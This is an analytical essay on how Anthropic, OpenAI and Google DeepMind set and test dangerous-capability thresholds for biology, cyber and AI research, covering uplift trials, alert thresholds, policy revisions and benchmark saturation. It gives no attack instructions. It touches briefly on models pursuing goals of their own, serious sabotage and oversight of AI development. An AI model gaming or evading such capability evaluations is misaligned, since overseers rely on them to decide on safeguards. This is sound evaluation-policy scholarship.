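# Early warning for higher AI capability thresholds: what the 2024 to 2026 record implies

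## How capability warnings work and how they performed at the first tier

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether the models could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a policy that ties these tests to safeguards. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it needs stronger protection against misuse or theft of the model.

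The thresholds come in tiers. In biology, the first tier covers help for people with little training, and the higher tier covers help for experts and state programmes. Anthropic calls its first-tier safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI calls its first tier High, and Google DeepMind calls its own Uplift Level 1, where uplift means how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. In 2025, all three companies announced that a model had come close enough to one of these thresholds to need action. Their experience is the first evidence on whether capability tests can give warning of the higher tier.

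### From threat model to alert threshold

The work starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm, by what route, and what stops them now. Anthropic set one out in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that it published with the model. This threat model covers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measures the model's help against what these people could have done with the tools available in 2023. The capability threshold follows from the threat model and is the least ability a model would need to contribute to the harm.

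Developers cannot test for that ability by having somebody build the weapon, so they use precursor tests, which measure an easier ability that a model should show before it reaches the dangerous one. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The precursor was the ability to do a range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that cannot do those tasks presumably cannot do the whole job, and under an earlier policy Anthropic accepted failure on them as enough to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

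Ruling out means showing with evidence that a model is below a threshold. Failing a precursor test can provide that evidence, but passing one leaves the question open because the model may still lack other abilities the dangerous task requires. Anthropic therefore distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests, which must show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to build and usually need trials with human participants. Most of the tests on Claude Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

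The timing of a warning matters as much as the result. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) promised that Google DeepMind would run "early warning evaluations" often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". Notice is the time between the warning and a model reaching the capability threshold. To provide this notice, the second version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), added an alert threshold, a score that flags when a model may reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests.

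If the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80% and new models gain about 15 points between rounds of testing, the alert belongs at 65% or lower. A model scoring 66% could have a successor above 80% by the next round. If progress speeds up, 65% is too high, and Google DeepMind reserves the right to test more often or move the alert. Once a model reaches the alert, the company judges how close it is to the dangerous level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which can include holding back release or further development.

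The size of that margin depends on a forecast of how fast models improve. Anthropic's first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin expressed as growth in the scale of the model. In the October 2024 entry of its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If progress is steady, doubling the interval requires a margin about twice as wide.

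Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a rule for cases that the tests do not settle. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that a model needed the higher safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a matching rule, which is to label the model "cannot rule out" and apply safeguards accordingly. In both cases the designation is precautionary, meaning that the company treats a model as over the threshold because nobody can show that it is under. Models were normally placed in the first tier this way.

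People often conflate three questions about the 2024 to 2026 record: whether there was a warning, whether it came early enough for anyone to prepare, and whether it was right about the model.

### The alarms of 2025 and early 2026

The best-documented warning came from a trial with human participants. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic recruited outsiders through two contractors, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic had described in an earlier account of these trials as the most accessible alternative to a model. The other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points,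 an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, and had been 1.53 times for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at an acceptable level and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still declined to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, because it considered the result too close. The scores support that decision, since the control group averaged 25% and an uplift of 2.8 times therefore corresponds to a score of 70%. That is seven points above the Opus 4 average, within that average's stated margin of 13 points.

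The other test results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above Anthropic's 0.80 cutoff for ruling the capability in, and 0.72 on a second, in a middle range that calls for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for the previous model and a cutoff of 27. Deloitte's biosecurity staff probed the model for three days and saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many people. Anthropic did not treat the one virology score as enough to declare that the model had crossed the capability threshold. It released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution, with classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related exchanges and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

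Few developers had this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one trial, Anthropic's.

OpenAI took the same step two months later. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, became the first model the company treated as High in biology. High is the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On ten very hard literature-search questions picked by the biosecurity group SecureBio, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found its knowledge close to a specialist's, but also found wrong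 details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that later gains, though each looked minor, can together take a model over the threshold without any single test showing it.

In cybersecurity, the first High designation came on 5 February 2026, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Here OpenAI built the warning explicitly out of precursor tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the company explained that it had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills. It matched a test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each test:

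- finding advanced exploits, tested with professional-level hacking puzzles;
- carrying an attack through from start to finish, tested in simulated networks;
- working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden, tested on known flaws in real web applications.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. In the simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Consistency improved much less. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, yet that model scored 87% on the web-application test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran the test's 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102. The company described passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, and it designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

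Google DeepMind set its alerts to go off below the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, also reports the first alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert but not the weapons one, and Google reported the same cyber result in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical cyber level.

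### How early the alarms came

Notice is the time from a warning until a model reaches the threshold. No company established when a model reached it, so the dates give only the time from a warning to a designation.

OpenAI's biology designation came 29 days after the company's public warning. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, but it gave no date. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said only that "some of the successors" of o3 should get there, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. Public health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA had those 29 days to prepare, but OpenAI had longer, since it had already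 put early versions of the safeguards into o3.

The cyber warning came somewhat earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and it repeated the sentence for GPT-5.2-Codex. The High designation came less than three months after the first warning. OpenAI says the safeguards took months of work, so that work must have taken up most of the time between the two or begun before the public warning.

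Anthropic spent the longest preparing. It published an outline of its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, and reports that it began putting the standard in place after Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not require it. The company says it did this because of how fast it expected progress to be. Its staff could see the next model coming and could have made that forecast without any formal alert score.

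Google DeepMind's weapons alert did worst on timing, although an alert threshold exists in order to come first. Deep Think was the first model to reach that alert, and for the same model Google could not initially rule out that it had reached the critical level as well. On what the company knew in August 2025, the buffer between the two might have been zero. The cyber alert left more room, but scores moved quickly inside it. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyber test, and three months later Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. (It solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish.)

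A warning can also be early for the developer without being early for everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released it but still not published its model card. Outsiders who relied on the card therefore had no warning from it at that point.

### Whether the alarms were right

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to have reported, after further study, that a model it could not clear at first was below the critical level. By November 2025 it had concluded that Deep Think did not reach that level for weapons. This was a false alarm in the everyday sense, but a useful alert must sometimes go off for models below the level.

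In September 2025 Google rewrote its framework to judge models by the additional real-world harm it would expect from them, rather than mainly by their capability. Gemini 3 Pro does not reach the weapons alert under the new version, although it did better than Deep Think on laboratory-biology questions and showed no significant change in its virology score. This is most likely because Google redefined the alert, not because the model knows less. The new definition may well be better, but the change makes the 2025 alerts hard to use as a test of whether the method works.

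Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might remove the safeguards if later testing showed that the model was below the threshold. A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found low scores reassuring and high scores highly ambiguous. They also noted that the control group in the uplift trial averaged 25%, so reaching the upper line, a fivefold uplift, would require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, but if the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached the upper line on that measure. Ho and Berg still thought the precaution largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and gave no good way to exclude it.

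Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the company's biology designation in similar terms. He said publicly that he could not be sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). This was a sound reason for acting, and he did not claim to have measured the risk. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This was more definite than the system card, in which OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" that level of capability. The security firm Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, also ran it on multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them.

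The first-tier warnings were partly successful as a basis for decisions. Developers received a signal and had safeguards in place when they released Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. A month after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model. The warnings mostly failed as measurements, because every designation was made by default and the closest thing to an observed threshold crossing was a single virology score. Developers could act by default partly because these safeguards imposed little burden. Anthropic's classifiers added only moderate computing costs, and logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex kept its advanced cyber abilities unless monitoring flagged their accounts.

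## What the higher thresholds say and how measurable they are

Treating a model as over the threshold by default disrupts development more at the higher tier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A company facing a halt will want firmer evidence than "we cannot rule it out", and how firm that evidence can be depends partly on how the company has worded the threshold.

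The table covers OpenAI's framework, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the three documents contains scores. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give details on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

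| Domain | Developer | Higher threshold | What would show a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons with catastrophic potential | A well-resourced team with the model does the whole job, from design to dissemination, without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
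| | OpenAI (Critical) | The model enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | An expert succeeds because of the model, or a laboratory under the model's control finishes the cycle |
| | Google DeepMind | None above the first level | |
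| Cybersecurity | Anthropic | None | |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | Without human intervention, the model finds unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and builds working exploits for them, across many critical systems that are in real use and hardened against attack. Alternatively, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the general goal | Working exploits across a range of well-defended systems, or a complete and novel attack on a defended network |
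| | Google DeepMind | None above the first level | |
| AI research | Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation | Research that runs without the researchers, or overall capability rising, or expected to rise, at twice the baseline rate |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An agent that outdoes the best human researchers, or a run of new generations at five times the old pace |
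| | Google DeepMind (automation) | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Any such team's work continuing without the team |
| | Google DeepMind (acceleration) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | A break in the trend that the company can trace to the model |

Several cells are empty. Google DeepMind's misuse levels stop at level 1 for weapons, cyber and the exploratory domain of harmful manipulation. Its April 2026 framework revision added "tracked" levels below some of the critical ones, for harm that is significant but not severe. Once a Google model reaches level 1 in cyber, there is no higher cyber threshold for the alert system to cover. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so OpenAI's Critical level is the only higher cyber threshold in the three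 documents.

### What it would take to settle each one

Anthropic is quite specific about the people in its weapons threshold. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and estimates that hundreds of specialists could otherwise do the work. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

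Nobody can run that experiment. A safe version, modeled on the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, would need a comparison group with a leading specialist on each team, and the graders would have to judge designs for weapons that have never existed. Anthropic will presumably have to test parts of the task and ask specialists whether those parts together amount to the whole.

OpenAI's weapons threshold is looser in one respect, because it states no baseline for the Critical level, while the High level is measured against the tools available in 2021. It is therefore unclear how much of an expert's success should be attributed to the model at the Critical level. The half of that level covering a full engineering or synthesis cycle is easier to check, since a laboratory could attempt much of it with a harmless organism.

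Cybersecurity is the most observable of the three domains, because an exploit either works or does not. It is still unclear how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI has already had to judge a model, Astra, against this threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, said it believed Astra had. The September post restates the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", and it leaves out the severity levels. OpenAI may just have been simplifying for a general audience, but an outsider checking the decision would want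 to know which version its evaluators used.

All three companies define their AI research thresholds partly by what a model can do and partly by how the pace of progress changes. The ability tests could give different results, since a model that could do all the research at four times the human cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google's. Google's acceleration level requires that progress has already accelerated "substantially", which the company does not quantify. Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace that it either observes or expects, so a forecast can trigger its threshold.

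The companies hold the evidence for these tests. Google DeepMind says it may judge its AI research levels from its own experience of speeding up research, because it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. That seems right, and it also means outsiders would struggle to reproduce the judgement.

### What doubled progress means

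Anthropic's doubling is easy to misread, and its policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the "effective" scale of AI grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means getting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

A year of progress at twice the normal rate brings an 81-fold scale-up, because progress of this kind compounds. Doubling the normal yearly factor of 9 would give only 18. In general, if the normal yearly factor is *g*, a year at *k* times the normal rate gives *g* to the power *k*.

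Anthropic adds that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Using the same numbers, if AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With computing power still growing threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress (27 is 9 to the power 1.5). Reaching 81-fold, or double the normal rate, with the same growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in the year, three times their usual pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, because researchers may still have to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

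AI could transform daily work at Anthropic well before the company's doubling test is met. The test also requires a baseline and a measure of "aggregate" AI capability, which the policy does not name. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress both with the rate it would have expected without significant AI contributions and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. It then has to judge whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly explain much of the doubling.

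### How Anthropic's definitions moved

Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024. On 31 March 2025 it split that threshold into a lower level, for entry-level research, and an upper level, for the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. The same update created a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

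Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It had decided that this commitment added needless complexity, because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. It still tested Claude Opus 4 against the higher thresholds two months later.

The biggest change came in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level research threshold, but warned that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped that threshold. The only AI research threshold in version 3.0 was a model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The weapons threshold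 no longer mentioned states, and covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Readers soon pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. Anthropic describes the edit on its website as not significantly changing the substance, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to how the company applies the threshold.

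The weapons threshold changed again in May, to the present wording about replacing a scarce specialist. The required harm fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, while the required help rose from "significantly help" to taking the place of an expert. A model that greatly sped up an expert team without replacing anyone might have crossed the threshold in April but not in June. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, might have crossed it only in June.

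In July Anthropic revisited its AI research threshold and decided that a model does not cross it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress, and that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good grounds to expect the trend to continue rather than speed up. This is coherent, but it gives less warning. If a chip shortage were hiding a large contribution from AI, the acceleration could appear all at once when the shortage eased. The other test, replacing the whole research staff, would still apply in the meantime. Anthropic concedes in the July changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

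These revisions have left the term "ASL-4" without much content. In the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the safety levels were the protections that each capability level required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next one. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the threshold for state weapons programmes to require ASL-4 safeguards, and planned to spell them out later. It now uses the levels only for protections it already maintains on existing models, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones. What it recommends instead, for the whole industry, is a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. (Its own plan for novel weapons is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses.)

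"ASL-4" in documents from before February 2026 means a planned standard that Anthropic has since abandoned. The current policy mentions "SL4", a level on a separate scale that the research organisation RAND drew up for protecting model weights.

### The case against OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI has kept its April 2025 wording, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the wording was poor from the start. The post objects that the threshold is triggered too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides when a model has met it.

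The post's estimate of how late OpenAI's threshold would trigger assumes that "several months" means six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace is two and a half years of progress, which the post rounds up to about three. This arithmetic is consistent with OpenAI's text. If "several months" means three, the result is 15 months of progress, which is still a lot to let pass before a halt. Anthropic's test requires only a doubling of the pace and has no waiting period.

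The author also dismisses the other indicator, the superhuman research agent, as arriving too late to act on. OpenAI calls it a "leading indicator", and it may come before the acceleration. But either indicator is enough to make a model Critical, so the agent's arrival gives no advance warning of that threshold.

The post passes over some earlier triggers, though. OpenAI has a High level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI writes that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical demands. It also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. These provisions would allow it to act in time, but the forecast has no number attached, and the only safeguard the framework lists for the High level is tighter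 security. (The post's quotation of the threshold also contains a sentence predicting speed-ups of 10 and 20 times, which is the author's own and not OpenAI's.)

The strongest complaint is about measurement. The framework defines a "generational" improvement only by one example, the step from OpenAI's model o1 to o3, and it has no way to establish that a later step is equivalent. The example of a speed-up "to just 4 weeks" implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. But a company could appear to speed up by releasing smaller updates more often, or to slow down by releasing rarely. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. It lists none for self-improvement, and the final decision also draws on "holistic judgment".

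I find one part of this argument less convincing.

The author suggests that a fivefold speed-up might already lie within measurement error, citing an Epoch AI estimate of how fast pre-training becomes more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold change is larger than the threefold range of that interval, while the twofold change the author prefers is smaller. The suggestion could still be right because, as the author adds, recent gains come mostly from later stages of training, where measurement is worse. But measurement error would count at least as heavily against Anthropic's lower threshold, because a lower multiplier is reached earlier but is harder to verify.

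The author notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. The framework does not require one in any category. OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its leadership makes the final decision. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. That answers part of the complaint, but the announced subjects do not include whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold.

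The post also describes an "escape hatch", a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection. The clause exists, but OpenAI must admit the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The author acknowledges these conditions in a footnote. The clause affects what OpenAI does after a warning but does not change the threshold. As a remedy, the author proposes a fixed limit on the length of task a model can complete, judged by an independent body.

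### What a warning is worth when the threshold can move

A warning says how close a model is to a threshold, so it loses meaning if the threshold changes. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it was getting hard to show that its models were below the entry-level research threshold. Two weeks later that threshold was gone, and the one that remained was much further off. Anyone following the public record could no longer tell whether the next model would have crossed the old threshold.

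Losing the old threshold mattered less in practice than this suggests, because most of the safeguard it triggered remained. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that risk, and version 3.0 kept a similar requirement under a new threshold for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage.

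OpenAI has removed one of its higher thresholds, the Critical level for persuasion. The first version of its framework defined that level as content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests.

 

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed answers from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive".

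There is still a good case for revising a badly drawn threshold. Under one reading of Anthropic's February wording, a model that doubled researchers' productivity would have crossed the threshold even if AI progress had barely changed. That would have been little evidence of the danger Anthropic had in mind. The older weapons wording had a similar weakness, since almost any capable model might "significantly help" a team of experts. Under the May version, a model would have to remove a particular bottleneck, which is named. If a vague threshold at this tier is left in place and nobody can rule out that a model has crossed it, the company must either stop work on weak evidence or find a reason to ignore its own rule.

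The timing of a revision matters, and so does whether outsiders can follow it. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company publishes each version with a log of them, so readers can at least see whether a threshold was raised or lowered. A developer could also report its results under both the old and new wording for a release or two, which would keep earlier warnings comparable with later ones.

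OpenAI's cyber threshold had the opposite problem. The company applied its 2025 definition to Astra, so the earlier warnings and the designation refer to the same threshold, but it had left the safeguards open. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before the company designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said that it "will evolve" the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

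## Why lower-tier tests reach their ceiling first, and how much notice that leaves

Even a fixed threshold gives no warning unless some test can show that a model is approaching it. Most of the tests developers relied on in 2025 were first-tier, and by 2026 the best models scored close to full marks on several of them. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between stronger models.

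Lower-tier tests predictably reached their ceiling first, because a test covers a limited range of difficulty. If the higher tier really is harder, models will answer nearly all the first-tier questions correctly before they reach the higher tier. A developer needs to know how long that interval will last and whether any test can still measure a model during it.

### The shape of a test score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a simple model of how scores behave. They built it to put results from different tests on one scale, because most AI tests saturate within years or even months. The score depends on the gap between the ability of the AI model, *C*, and the difficulty of the test, *D*:

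score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The number *a* sets how steeply the score rises around that point. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from almost 0% to almost 100%. If the test mixes easy and hard tasks, the same rise requires a larger gain in ability.

The curve is S-shaped and flat at both ends. In the table, *a* is 1, the first-tier test is centred at ability 0, and the higher-tier test is centred at ability 4. The distance of 4 is invented for illustration.

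| Ability of the model | Score on the first-tier test | Score on the higher-tier test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Going from ability 0 to ability 1 adds 23 points on the first-tier test. Going from 3 to 4, which brings the model to the middle of the higher tier, adds only 3 points. On a 60-question test, the first gain is worth 14 more right answers and the second fewer than two, which a model could get by luck. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues more generally that a test's power to distinguish systems depends disproportionately on items whose difficulty is close to the moving frontier.

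The higher-tier test has the opposite problem, since its score barely changes when a model is at ability 0 or 1. The two tests in the table overlap, so both scores are still changing around ability 2. If the higher-tier test were centred on 8, a model at ability 4 would score 98% on the lower-tier test and 2% on the higher-tier one, and its developer would see very little change in either score for a long stretch.

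Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with the newest tests in their data. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores came from the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think they probably overestimated how hard those tests are. A developer who made the same mistake with a higher-tier test would think the threshold was further away than it is.

Real tests fit the curve imperfectly. Some contain errors that would keep even a flawless AI model below 100%, and guessing alone earns about 25% on questions with four options. More seriously, the statistical model treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found exceptions across 179 AI models and 38 tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its overall ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving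 images.

### What a low score rules out

A model that scores 27% on the first-tier test in the table is about one unit below the centre of that test and five below the centre of the higher one, which is good evidence that it is not dangerous at the higher tier. A perfect score is much less informative, because it shows that a model is beyond the test's range but not how far beyond. A model at ability 4 would answer all 60 questions correctly about a third of the time, and a model at ability 6 would do so most of the time.

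Low scores are reassuring only if the test works. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. As of March 2026, the best score by any OpenAI model was 8.33%, and OpenAI used the test as part of its evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below the High level for AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions. The low scores were therefore partly due to flaws in the test, which made them weaker evidence than they had seemed.

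Refusals can also lower a model's score. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra got 63% right, below the expert baseline of 80%. It had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct, as OpenAI also did, added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats the higher figure as an upper bound, which is cautious, but on this test the way refusals are counted determines whether the model scores above or below the baseline.

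Finally, the tested ability has to be one that the dangerous task requires. In ProtocolQA, a model has to work out why a laboratory protocol with a deliberately inserted error failed. OpenAI uses an open-ended version with a threshold of 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 45% even with refusals counted as successes, and all the models compared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) were also below 54%. If this skill were indispensable, OpenAI could have ruled out the High level in biology all along. It treats Astra as High because the model passes the other three tests in the group. ProtocolQA in particular may deserve less weight because, as Ho and Berg note, a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

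### Forecasting a ceiling: capture the flag

OpenAI's three cyber precursor tests include capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to recover hidden text, the flag. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on these challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

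A straight line through those two figures passes 100% before the end of the year, but a score cannot exceed 100%. Extrapolating the log-odds of the score *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), avoids this problem. Under the S-shaped model, log-odds rise linearly with ability, so steady improvement gives a straight line over time.

- 27% has log-odds of −0.995.
- 76% has log-odds of 1.153.
- The rise of 2.148 over three months is about 0.72 a month.
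- 95% has log-odds of 2.944, which is 1.791 above the November figure.

Dividing 1.791 by 0.716 gives 2.5 months, so the score would reach 95% in early February 2026.

Two points from different models can illustrate this method, but they do not establish a trend. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding agent that can continue its work across several context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once). OpenAI names the resulting ability to sustain long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of that feature and found its hacking ability similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. On Irregular's results, the rate of progress over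 those three months was about zero.

OpenAI's scoring also makes models reach the ceiling sooner. The company counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 12 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five has a 93% chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93, if the attempts are independent). This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do at its best, but the score can be near its maximum while most attempts still fail.

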